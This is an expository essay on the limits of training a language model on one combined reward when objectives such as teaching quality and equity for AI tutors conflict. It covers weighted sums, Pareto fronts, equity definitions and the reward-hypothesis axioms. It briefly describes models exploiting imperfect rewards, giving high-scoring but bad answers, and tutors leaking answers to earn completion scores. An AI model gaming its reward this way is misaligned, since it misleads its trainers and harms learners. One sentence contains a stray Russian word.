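# The limits of a single reward when objectives such as teaching quality and equity conflict

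## How a language model is trained on one number

A language model is a program that produces text in steps, each time giving a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then adjust it to make its answers more useful. Much of this adjustment relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some procedure scores each one with a single number called the reward, and the training program changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

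Designers usually want a model to meet several objectives, each with its own measure. They may want answers to be correct, short and safe, or an AI tutor to teach well and treat all learners fairly. Ordinary reinforcement learning accepts only one number per answer, so the designer must first combine the measures into that number. When the objectives conflict, combining the measures can lose things the designer cared about.

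### What training maximises

A policy is the model's rule for choosing what to say. It usually involves chance: the same question, put ten times, can bring ten different answers, and the policy fixes how probable each of them is. Training therefore aims at expected reward, which is the average over the prompts in the training set and over the answers that the policy would give to them. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the reward. The goal is then to find the policy π that makes

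E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π,

as large as possible. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal for language models in this form. In the usual set-up, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, the reward arrives once, for the whole answer.

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it solves an arithmetic problem in 30% of its attempts, its expected reward on that problem is 0.3, and training adjusts the model to raise that number. Averaging rewards across questions hides how they are spread, so a model that answers every question correctly half the time has the same expected reward as one that always gets half of the questions right and the rest wrong.

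### One round of training

In each round of training, the current model answers a prompt several times, often about eight, and these answers form a rollout group. The scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and the answer's advantage is that reward minus the group's average. If four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the best answer has an advantage of +0.3, the worst has −0.3, and the other two have advantages of zero. The training program then changes the model's internal parameters slightly to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model answers new prompts, and the cycle repeats many times.

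Group-relative training, a now common family of methods, compares each answer with its own rollout group. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, uses a second learned model to predict the expected score. It also stops rewarding an update once an answer's probability has moved past a set limit, which keeps each step small.

The group-relative methods give every word of an answer the same advantage, as Lambert notes. If the best of the four answers above contained one bad sentence, the update would make that sentence more probable too.

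### The penalty for drifting away

The reward is rarely a perfect measure of what the designer wants, and hard training on an imperfect measure can produce answers that score well and are bad. Lambert's examples of training gone wrong include repeated text, sudden switches of language and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but extremely wrong. To limit this, developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version, π₀. The quantity to maximise becomes

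E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

To estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one samples answers from the current model, divides each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models agree. The designer sets β, the weight of the penalty. If training has doubled an answer's probability, the logarithm is about 0.69, so a β of 0.1 lowers the answer's reward by about 0.07.

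The policy that maximises this quantity gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, its odds relative to the other therefore increase by a factor of about 2.7. Two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the starting model.

Most systems that learn from human ratings still use the penalty. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have removed it because their training runs are longer and their rewards are harder to exploit. Where the penalty remains, the training target is already a compromise between two aims, and β sets their relative weight.

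### Where the scores come from

For some tasks, a program can check the outcome by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. These checks use few resources, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of errors in rewards, points out that being able to verify an answer does not determine what to reward or by how much. A developer may also care about the style or length of a correct answer.

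Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model uses to judge the answer. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Some of its ten criteria are almost mechanical to check, such as whether the answer names exactly five artefacts, while others require taste, such as whether the language stimulates curiosity.

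A third source is a reward model. Raters, who may be people or other AI systems, compare pairs of answers, and developers train a model to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. That model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

Developers mix these sources. For the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Magistral, they added small rewards for following a set format and for not changing language partway through the reasoning.

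### How several scores become one

The commonest way to merge scores is the weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Each r is the score on one objective, and each w is a fixed weight that sets how much that objective counts. In *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics, the judge marks every criterion as pass or fail and all the weights are equal, so the reward is the share of criteria that the answer meets. *QUBRIC* (2026) separates general criteria, such as safety and factuality, from criteria written for the particular question, and gives each set its own weight. Other rubrics give essential points a weight of up to 5 and common mistakes a negative weight.

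*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2024) notes that any weighted sum of rewards is equivalent to having used a single reward from the start. The weighted sum is still convenient, because a designer will usually find it easier to describe helpfulness and safety separately than to describe their blend.

The weakness is that different answers can get the same total. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers that are both helpful enough, but only one of which is dangerously harmful. Their totals are equal because the harmful answer's extra helpfulness offsets its harm. With equal weights, for example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, as do scores of 0.5 and 0.5.

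### Two scores in an everyday choice

A trip across town illustrates a few terms that make such conflicts easier to describe. The traveller cares about speed and cost, each scored from 0 to 10, where higher is better.

| Journey | Speed | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 10 | 0 |
| Tram | 4 | 4 |
| Bus | 3 | 4 |
| Walking | 0 | 10 |

The pair of scores for a journey is its reward vector, which lists one score for each objective. A scalarisation is any rule that turns a reward vector into one number, such as taking the weighted sum of the scores or taking the lowest score.

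A journey is Pareto optimal if no other journey is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The bus is not Pareto optimal, because the tram costs the same and is faster. The other three are, because switching between any two of them improves one score and worsens the other. Their score pairs, (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), make up the Pareto front. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) applies the same definition to policies, whose scores are the average rewards they earn on each objective. Choosing between points on the front takes a further judgement, in this case about how much money a faster trip is worth.

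The weights in a scalarisation encode that judgement. With a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on cheapness, the taxi wins with 7 points. With the weights reversed, walking wins. The tram never wins, because its total is 4 for any weights that add up to one, while the better of taxi and walking always scores at least 5. Under the lowest-score rule, the tram wins.

Someone who tossed a coin each morning to choose between the taxi and walking would average 5 on both scores. If only averages matter, this beats the tram, which is then no longer on the front. But every journey would get a 0 on one of the scores. Applying the lowest-score rule to the averages therefore gives 5, while applying it to each journey and then averaging gives 0. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats these as two separate criteria for judging a policy. With a weighted sum, both orders give the same result.

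### Three ways to lose something

Some of what a designer wants can be lost at three points before it reaches the trained model's behavior. Distinguishing these points is useful because fixing a loss at one does not fix losses at the others.

The goal may not be expressible as a single reward. The reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising a single reward, and where that fails, no weighting of the objectives will help. For example, a designer might want no group of learners to fall far behind another. Whether that goal is met depends on thousands of dialogues taken together, but the usual training loop rewards one dialogue at a time.

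Even when every score is sound, the combining rule may hide differences between answers or exclude acceptable policies. It hides a difference when a harmless answer and a harmful one get the same total. It excludes a policy when no setting of the rule would select it. *gTLO* (2022), which proposes a non-linear alternative, explains that fixed weights reach only policies in the convex regions of the Pareto front, the parts that bulge outwards. The tram was excluded because it lies where the front curves inwards.

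Finally, the training algorithm can discard differences that the rewards did contain. If every answer in a rollout group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, whether the answers were all perfect or all useless. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The algorithm can also lose differences between prompts, because subtracting the group average gives rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 on one prompt the same advantages as rewards of 0.3 and 0.1 on another, even though the model did far worse on the second.

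### Why a tutor is a useful test

Training on one number is difficult for an AI tutor because helping a learner finish a task can conflict with helping the learner learn. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 students, in which free access to GPT-4 raised scores during mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A reward based on finished exercises would have favoured that assistant. The two aims do not always conflict, though. In a trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) tested a model adapted for teaching, with human tutors checking every message. Its pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for pupils taught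 only by human tutors. Developers can also train for both aims at once. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) rewarded an AI tutor for a simulated student's later success and penalised it when AI judges rejected its teaching.

Fairness is a second problem for a single reward, because learners use the same help differently. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people who had practised fractions with an AI assistant later solved 71% of test problems without it, against 77% in the control group. Among the AI users, those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This gap may partly reflect differences between the people, since they chose how to use the assistant, but the 71%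 average hides it whatever the cause. A rising average can also hide unequal gains. Training on the average would favour a tutor that adds 20 points to the test scores of half its learners and 2 points to those of the other half, an average gain of 11, over one that adds 10 points for everyone.

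## Measuring teaching quality and equity separately

Before combining any scores, a designer has to decide what each one measures. Teaching quality and equity each have several plausible measures, and a tutor that ranks first on one measure can rank last on another. The scores should также be kept separate at this stage, because anyone with the full reward vector can try other weights later, but the separate scores can't be recovered from a total.

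### Pedagogical utility

The easiest outcome to record is whether the learner solved the problem the tutor was helping with, which a program can check at the end of every dialogue. But this score credits the learner with the tutor's work, so a tutor that hands over the solution, known as answer leakage, earns full marks. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, exam scores fell after practice with GPT-4. The experiment also included a second assistant, set up to help in the way teachers advised. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a tutor for university courses, points out that the second assistant's safeguards reduced the harm on the exam, but that this is not evidence of a positive gain.

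Pedagogical utility means how much tutoring improves what a learner can later do alone, so it must be measured on new problems that the learner solves without help. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured it on a large scale using the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Students answered 27 questions, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then answered 27 new questions. The learning gain is the second score minus the first, in percentage points. The researchers varied which test came first so that an easier second test would not be mistaken for learning. The tutors saw each student's mistakes on the first test but never saw the questions on the second.

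Across 2,383 participants, students with an AI tutor gained about 6 points more than those who watched videos, and AI and human tutoring gave equivalent gains. The comparison with the video group matters because people may improve on a second test just from having taken the first. But no group practised alone, so some of the 6 points may come from an hour of exercises rather than the tutoring.

An unaided test can also be very short. Liu and colleagues took the assistant away without warning after 12 fraction problems and set everyone the same three new ones. With three problems, each person can get only one of four scores, which is enough to compare large groups but gives little information about any one learner.

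Evaluators also choose when to measure learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested students right after a study session and again a week later. Students without AI improved by about one standard deviation during the session, and those with access to AI improved by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more. A smaller advantage remained after a week. The immediate figure may be slightly too high, since students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Students with access did not rate their own knowledge any higher, so a survey of learners would have missed the effect.

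Tests like these are rare because they need real learners and take time. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra et al., 2026) sorted 88 studies of AI tutoring by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Of these, 76 had at least assessed the quality of the teaching, and 27 had also examined what happened next in the dialogue or task. Only 10 had measured learning in people, and one had tested transfer to new material or retention after a delay. Not all of the 88 studies set out to show that a tutor works, so the low numbers are not a failure rate.

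The usual substitute is a rubric for teaching moves. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) applied one with eight criteria to feedback from two AI tutors in a programming course at Berkeley. The criteria include finding the student's mistake, not revealing the answer and making clear what to do next. A language model labelled each message, and a tutor's score on a criterion is the share of its messages with the desired label. The newer tutor, which checked for common misconceptions before replying, withheld the answer in 99.7% of messages, compared with 94.0% for the older one. It made the next step clear in 88.0% of messages, compared with 89.2% for the older one. That second difference is small enough to be chance in the sample analysed, though Niousha and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off between withholding answers and giving usable advice.

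They then measured how much of the feedback students acted on. On each of five assignments, students acted on a larger share of the newer tutor's sentences, by 9 to 21 percentage points, while the tutors differed by no more than 6 points on any rubric criterion. The two tutors served different year groups, so differences between the students may explain part of this. Even so, the rubric alone would have made the tutors look much more alike than they were in use.

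Rubric scores and learning gains can also diverge. Northcutt and colleagues had expert tutors compare the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and searched the transcripts for six teaching behaviours. Some models that did poorly on these evaluations still matched human tutors on learning gains. The researchers suspect that speed helped, because in mathematics faster replies were associated with more messages from students and more correct practice. A designer who uses a rubric to see how a tutor behaves therefore also needs an unaided test to find out whether that behaviour helps students learn.

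### The assistance dilemma

A criterion against revealing the answer treats less help as better, but research on teaching does not support that as a general rule. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven reviewed experiments with Cognitive Tutors, a family of computer tutors, and called the problem of balancing giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma". Too much help lets the learner skip the thinking that the exercise was for, while too little leaves the learner stuck or practising a wrong method.

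LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page by a research centre on learning, argues that the best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows, so neither advocates of direct instruction nor advocates of discovery will be right in general. A pupil who has never added fractions with different denominators may learn most from a complete worked solution, while one who has added ten such pairs correctly may learn more from explaining why the method works.

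Ordinary training pushes language models towards giving more help. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) observes that this kind of helpfulness is often at odds with learning. The principles from its interviews with educators say that a tutor should not give away solutions prematurely, but should also notice when a learner is struggling and step in. Whether a solution is premature is hard to score because it depends on the state of the learner rather than the content of the message.

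Many automatic scores avoid the difficulty by favoring one side. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on pairs of replies to a student. In much of the training data, the preferred reply was a guiding question and the rejected one gave steps of the solution. The model distinguished expert teachers' replies from novices' with high accuracy, so it captures something real about good teaching. Its scores also showed that models good at solving problems were often weak at teaching. But a tutor that always answers with a question could score well even when a pupil needs a worked example.

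Zhang, Ross and colleagues make this criticism in *When Help is Unhelpful* and propose a score that depends on whether the moment calls for support or more challenge. Experienced mathematics teachers read 122 transcripts of human tutoring and marked 1,536 points where the tutor made, or should have made, an important choice. The researchers used the teachers' notes to identify 738 of these as moments to make the task more accessible and 260 as moments to demand more. In the test, a language model takes over from the human tutor at a marked point and exchanges a few turns with a simulated student. The model scores well if it supports the student at the first kind of moment and raises the difficulty at the second.

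Models told only to tutor well often made the task easier than necessary and rarely made it harder. Their choices improved substantially when the prompt described the trade-off. The simulated students learned unrealistically easily, so the researchers used the test to assess only the models' choices, not how much a real pupil would gain.

Learners with different prior knowledge need different amounts of help, so a tutor that gives everyone the same amount will suit some better than others. A tutor that gives little help may work well for well-prepared learners but leave the rest stuck. An average across all learners would hide this difference, so equity needs its own measure.

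### Five definitions of equity

An example with made-up numbers makes the definitions easier to compare. A school has 100 learners, 80 well prepared for a course (group A) and 20 not (group B). It can choose among four tutoring styles, each of which gives every learner one hour. The gains below are in points on an unaided test.

| Style | Gain, group A | Gain, group B | Mean gain | Gap in gains | Lowest group gain |
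|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 5 | 17 | 15 | 5 |
| Q | 14 | 11 | 13.4 | 3 | 11 |
| R | 16 | 8 | 14.4 | 8 | 8 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The mean counts every learner equally, so group A has four fifths of the weight. For style P, the mean is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17.

**Equal treatment** means giving every learner the same teaching, such as the same time or the same exercises. All four styles meet this definition for time, including P, under which group A gains four times as much as group B. The definition is easy to check because it doesn't use test results, but this also means it can't be used to distinguish the styles.

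**Equal gains** means that every group improves by the same amount. Only style S achieves this. Equal gains preserve existing differences, so if group A started 30 points ahead, it finishes 30 points ahead.

A small gap can mean a small difference in gains or in final scores, and the designer has to specify which. Ranked by the gap in gains, the styles from best to worst are S, Q, R and P. Group A starts ahead, and none of the styles narrows its lead in final scores. P widens the lead by 15 points, R by 8 and Q by 3, while S leaves it unchanged. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on work tasks. Participants with less education did modestly better on a follow-up exercise after using an AI assistant, but not by enough to offset the head start of those with more education. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but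 Not Fair Enough*, use the more demanding standard, under which an outcome is equitable when learners from different backgrounds reach the same level of knowledge.

**A high floor** concerns only the group that does worst. The designer can either maximise the lowest gain, which favours Q, or set a minimum gain that every group must reach. A minimum of 8 points would allow Q and R but rule out P and S. Gains above the floor don't count under this definition, so P and S rank equally even though group A gains 15 points more under P.

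**Mastery for every learner** replaces comparison between groups with a target for each person. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, give it a formal definition. Their subject is software that estimates from a student's answers which skills the student has mastered. A course teaches K skills, and a tutoring policy π chooses the next exercise or decides to stop. Write T_s(π) for the expected time until the policy stops teaching student s, and L_s(π) for the number of skills the student can be expected to have mastered by then. The policy is equitable for that student if

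L_s(π) = K and T_s(π) = min { T_s(π′) : L_s(π′) = K },

where the minimum runs over all policies π′ that teach the student every skill. In words, the student masters everything, and no other policy would have got there sooner. A tutoring system is equitable if this holds for all its students.

No real tutor can meet this standard, because it would have to know the best sequence of exercises for each student from the start. The definition also assumes that every student can master every skill, although Tschiatschek and colleagues note that one could substitute each student's own maximum. For practical use, they compare two policies that teach the same number of skills and call one more equitable if no student takes longer under it. Doroudi and Brunskill's definition instead lets slow learners take as long as they need. Both papers acknowledge that, without a time limit, a tutor could reach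 equal knowledge by giving everyone an enormous number of exercises.

The table contains only group averages, so it cannot show whether any style achieves mastery. Group B's 11 points under Q could mean that all 20 learners gained 11, or that ten gained 22 and ten gained nothing. Both cases would meet a floor set for groups, but the second would fail a floor set for individuals.

The school's decision therefore depends heavily on the definition. P has the highest mean gain, S the smallest gap and Q the highest floor. R leads on none of these measures, but it has a higher mean gain than Q and a higher floor than P, so a school could reasonably prefer it as a compromise.

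Any flaw in a measure of learning also affects an equity measure based on it. If the school counted solved practice problems instead of unaided test scores, a tutor that gave everyone the answers would bring both groups to 100%. The gap would be zero and the floor would be as high as possible, even if no student had learned anything.

### Levelling down

Suppose the school moves from style P to style S. Group A loses 15 points, group B gains nothing, and the gap disappears. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures for machine learning have this result in practice, because they define fairness as a smaller difference between groups. It proposes minimum thresholds for each group instead.

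The choice of measure determines whether levelling down looks like a sensible option, even before the designer sets any weights. If the school scores each style on mean gain and on the gap, S, the style that levels down, is Pareto optimal because no other style has a gap of zero. If the school replaces the gap with the lowest group gain, S is no longer Pareto optimal because Q and R are better on both scores.

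The gap still has some value as a measure. When learners compete for a fixed number of university places, rank matters as well as score, and group B's chances may improve when group A learns less. But if the goal is to understand fractions, group B gains nothing from group A's loss. Reporting each group's gain beside the gap at least lets readers see when the gap narrowed only because group A learned less.

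### Real and apparent conflicts

Teaching quality and equity conflict only if the designer has no way to improve both. Choosing between the invented styles S and Q involves no conflict, because Q has both a higher mean gain and a higher minimum gain. Choosing between P and Q does involve a conflict, because moving from P to Q raises the minimum gain by 6 points but lowers the mean gain by 3.6 points. Real tutors can also be worse than an alternative on every measure considered. In the GRE study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher mean gain, a lower cost and faster replies than GPT-5.5 Pro, so a school choosing between the two on these measures would have faced no trade-off.

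Adding a better option may also remove a conflict between existing options. If a new style kept group A's gain of 20 and gave group B 11, its mean would be 18.2 and it would beat both P and Q. Such a style would probably have to adapt to the learner. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated the benefit of adapting, using slow learners with a 5% chance of learning a skill at each exercise and fast learners with a 30% chance. They compared fixed amounts of practice with a program that used each learner's answers to estimate the probability that the learner had the skill, and ended practice when that probability reached 95%.

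The adaptive program left 5.5% of slow learners and 0.3% of fast learners without the skill. Those who learned it did about five more exercises than they needed. A tutor who gave everyone the same amount of practice would have had to set about 46 unnecessary exercises per learner to make the difference between the groups as small. Much of the apparent conflict between equity and learners' time thus came from giving everyone equal practice.

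The remaining difference arose because the program assumed one average speed of learning. With a separate, correct model for each group, 3.0% of slow learners and 2.0% of fast learners lacked the skill. Slow learners did better, but the gap also shrank because fast learners did worse. Doroudi and Brunskill attribute this to the 95% threshold, which allows some failures in either group, and note that a higher threshold would reduce failures but require more practice.

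More teaching time can work the same way. A common rule in learning software stops practice after a set number of correct answers in a row. In the simulation, stopping after three left 10.3% of slow learners and 0.9% of fast learners without the skill. Stopping after five cut these to 0.4% and 0.02%, so both groups did better and the gap almost closed. Stopping after five also took more time, because unnecessary exercises rose from about four per learner to about ten.

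In the invented school, a second hour for group B might raise its gains without taking anything from group A. With human tutors, the 20 extra hours would cost $1,500 at Northcutt and colleagues' reference rate of $75 an hour. The cheapest AI tutor in their study cost about 7 cents a session, or less than $1.50 for all 20 learners. At that price, money would hardly limit the school, but group B would still give up an hour that group A keeps. Doroudi and Brunskill's definition does not count that hour against equity, whereas Tschiatschek and colleagues' definition requires the tutor not to waste any of it.

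Some differences are too small to act on. The GRE study's figures imply that individual gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points. If gains in the invented school varied as much, the measured gap between the group of 80 learners and the group of 20 would have a standard error of about 4 points, and only a gap of 8 or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Style P's gap of 15 would be large enough, but Style Q's gap of 3 would not. The school would need about 700 learners, in the same proportions, to detect a gap of 3 clearly.

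## Testing whether one number can express the goal

Before setting any weights, a designer should check whether a single reward can express the goal. Researchers in reinforcement learning often assume that it can. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, under which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one number that the learning system receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out five conditions, or axioms, for the hypothesis to hold. A designer can write a goal as a reward on single steps if and only if the goal meets all five.

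### Goals as preferences

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories. A history is the step-by-step record of an interaction, and in tutoring one step might be a learner's message and the tutor's reply. The same tutor can produce many dialogues, so the preferences must also cover lotteries, in which each of several histories has some probability. A reward expresses the goal if it puts every pair of lotteries in the order the designer prefers, including pairs that don't contain the best lottery.

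In the invented school from the previous section, tutoring styles P, Q and R have mean gains of 17, 13.4 and 14.4 points. Group B, the less prepared learners, gains 5 points under P, 11 under Q and 8 under R. For simplicity, suppose that each style produces exactly these gains and that a coin toss between two styles counts as a lottery. A coin toss between P and Q then has an expected gain of 8 points for group B and an expected mean gain of 15.2.

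### Completeness and transitivity

**Completeness** requires that, for every pair of lotteries, either one is better or the two are equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) doubts that every goal can meet this condition. It cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may be incomparable in the same way, and a school could consider teaching quality and equity incomparable too.

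Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. If the school thought P and Q were equally good, adding half a point for every learner under P would make P the better choice. If the school still couldn't say which was better after that addition, its preferences would be incomplete. The Pareto ranking is also incomplete, since it places Q above style S, which gives everyone 5 points, but does not rank P against Q.

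A single reward always ranks styles P and Q. If the reward is the mean gain plus half of group B's gain, P scores 19.5 and Q scores 18.9. In that formula, two points for group B are worth one point on the mean, even if no one at the school believes this. The school has to choose a style, but it could choose one without thinking it was better than the other.

**Transitivity** requires that if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. A sensible-looking rule can violate this. Suppose the school decides by group B's gain, but ignores differences of less than 4 points because it can't measure them reliably, and decides those cases by the mean. R beats Q and P beats R on the mean, since group B's gains differ by only 3 points in each case. But Q beats P on group B's gain, because there the difference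 is 6 points. No scores for P, Q and R can reproduce this circular ranking. The school can avoid it by counting small differences in full and dealing with the measurement problem separately, for example by testing more learners.

### Independence and a floor

**Independence** means that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options should not change which one someone prefers. If they prefer an apple to a banana, they should also prefer a coin flip that gives them an apple or chocolate to one with the same odds that gives them a banana or chocolate.

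Now suppose the school adopts Rule 1: choose the highest mean gain, provided that group B's expected gain is at least 8 points.

| Choice | Group B's expected gain | Mean gain | Meets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 8 | 14.4 | Yes |
| P | 5 | 17 | No |
| Even mix of R and Q | 9.5 | 13.9 | Yes |
| Even mix of P and Q | 8 | 15.2 | Yes |

Under Rule 1, R is better than P because P falls below the floor. Mixing each with Q reverses the order, because both mixes meet the floor and the one containing P has the higher mean.

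No single reward can rank option R above option P while ranking an even mix of P and Q above an even mix of R and Q. The expected reward of an even mix is the average of the rewards for its two parts, so if R has a higher reward than P, mixing R with Q also gives a higher expected reward than mixing P with Q.

Under Rule 1, the best mix of the school's styles is the coin toss between P and Q. A reward could make the coin toss optimal only if it scored P and Q equally, because the average of two unequal numbers is below the larger one. But then P alone would also be optimal, and P falls below the floor.

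Rule 1 is a small example of a constrained problem, in which a designer maximises one reward and sets limits on others. Such problems are common. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári remarks in his 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that most problems people want to solve seem easiest to specify with several objectives.

### Continuity and strict priorities

**Continuity** requires that if someone ranks three lotteries from best to worst, some mix of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

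Suppose the school adopts Rule 2, which ranks styles by group B's gain and uses the mean gain only to break ties. Q is now best, followed by R and then P, so to pass the test, some mix of Q and P must be exactly as good as R. With a 50% chance of Q, the mix matches R's 8 points for group B and has a higher mean, so it is better than R. With a 49.9% chance of Q, group B's expected gain is 7.994 points, so the mix is worse than R. No mix ties with R, because a chance of Q of 50% or more makes the mix better and any lower chance makes it worse.

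Rule 1 also violates continuity. It ranks R first, Q second and P third, but adding any chance of P to R takes group B below the floor, so every such mix ranks below Q.

Rules like Rule 2 are called lexicographic because they compare scores the way a dictionary compares words, letter by letter. In the 1950s Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence can always be represented by a list of numbers compared in this way, even if they violate continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extended the result to sequential decisions in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. In one of their examples, the first priority is to reach a goal and the second is to take as little time as possible. The mastery standard of Tschiatschek and colleagues has the same structure, because its first priority is that the student learns every skill and its second is time.

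Shakerinava and colleagues also found that with lexicographic goals, as with ordinary rewards, there is always a policy that involves no random choices and is best from every starting point. With constrained goals, there may be no such policy, as the coin toss under Rule 1 illustrates.

In practice, breaking continuity may matter very little. Suppose the school's reward is group B's gain plus one hundredth of the mean gain. Q scores 11.134, R 8.144, P 5.17 and S 5.05, which is the order that Rule 2 gives. The reward departs from Rule 2 only on near ties. For example, the mix with a 49.9% chance of Q scores 8.146 and beats R, although it gives group B 0.006 points less, a loss no school could detect. But to choose a small enough weight, the designer needs to know roughly how much the mean can vary.

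### Temporal indifference and the theorem

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. They guarantee a utility function u that gives every history a number and every lottery the average of its histories' numbers. Bowling and colleagues added a fifth axiom, **temporal indifference**, so that a history's number can be built up from rewards on single steps.

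Suppose a first step t can be followed by either of two continuations, A or B. The axiom requires the difference in value between "t, then A" and "t, then B" to equal γ(t) times the difference in value between A and B. The multiplier γ(t) ranges from 0 to 1 and depends only on the step. A step can therefore make later events matter less, or not at all, but it cannot reverse which continuation is better. If γ(t) is 1 and a coin toss decides between A and B, putting t before only A is as good as putting it before only B.

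A set of preferences meets all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a multiplier γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h, and higher utility always means a more preferred lottery. For a history of three steps, the utility is

r(t₁) + γ(t₁) · r(t₂) + γ(t₁) · γ(t₂) · r(t₃).

With rewards of 1, 2 and 4 and multipliers of one half, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

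The formula follows from the axioms in a few lines. The proof sets the utility of the empty history to zero and defines r(t) as the utility of the history that contains only t. It then applies the fifth axiom with h as one continuation and the empty history as the other. The difference between u(t·h) and r(t) must therefore equal γ(t) times u(h), which gives the formula. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

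The preferences determine the reward only up to its scale, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves the goal unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express.

Good teaching can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a tutor should show a worked solution only after the learner has tried the problem. A guiding question is then better than a worked solution before the attempt, but worse after it. The attempt reverses the order of the two continuations, which no multiplier between 0 and 1 can do.

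### Why only weighted sums pass

The axioms are hard to apply to a real goal because a designer would have to think about every possible lottery. Skalse and Abate (2024) give a more direct test in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They consider a designer who has several step rewards, computes each policy's expected total on each one, and ranks policies by a rule that uses only those totals. They prove that if one step reward can reproduce this ranking, so can a weighted sum of the original rewards. A single reward therefore can't express a rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum.

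The proof describes each policy by how often it is expected to take each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected total for any step reward is then the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward. Any two policies with the same totals on all the original rewards must rank equally, because the ranking depends only on those totals. The single reward must therefore give them equal totals too. For sums of this kind, this requires the single reward's total to be a weighted sum of the original totals. Much of the technical work is showing that the available policies are varied enough for this last step to hold.

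The single reward can't include anything that the original scores left out. For example, if the ranking rule looks only at learning gains, two tutors with equal gains must tie, but a bonus for short replies would rank the one with shorter replies higher.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four kinds of rule. Each fails except in special cases, and the invented school falls under one of these exceptions.

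| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one reward is enough | In the invented school |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexMax | By the first score, with later scores breaking ties | The scores that vary all give the same ranking or its exact reverse | Rule 2 fails |
| MaxMin | By the lowest score | One score is never higher than any other | Maximising the lowest group gain passes |
| MaxSat | By the number of scores that reach their thresholds | No threshold separates any two policies | Counting how many groups gain at least 8 points fails |
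| ConSat | By a second score, once the first reaches a threshold | The scores agree, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy meets it | Rule 1 fails |

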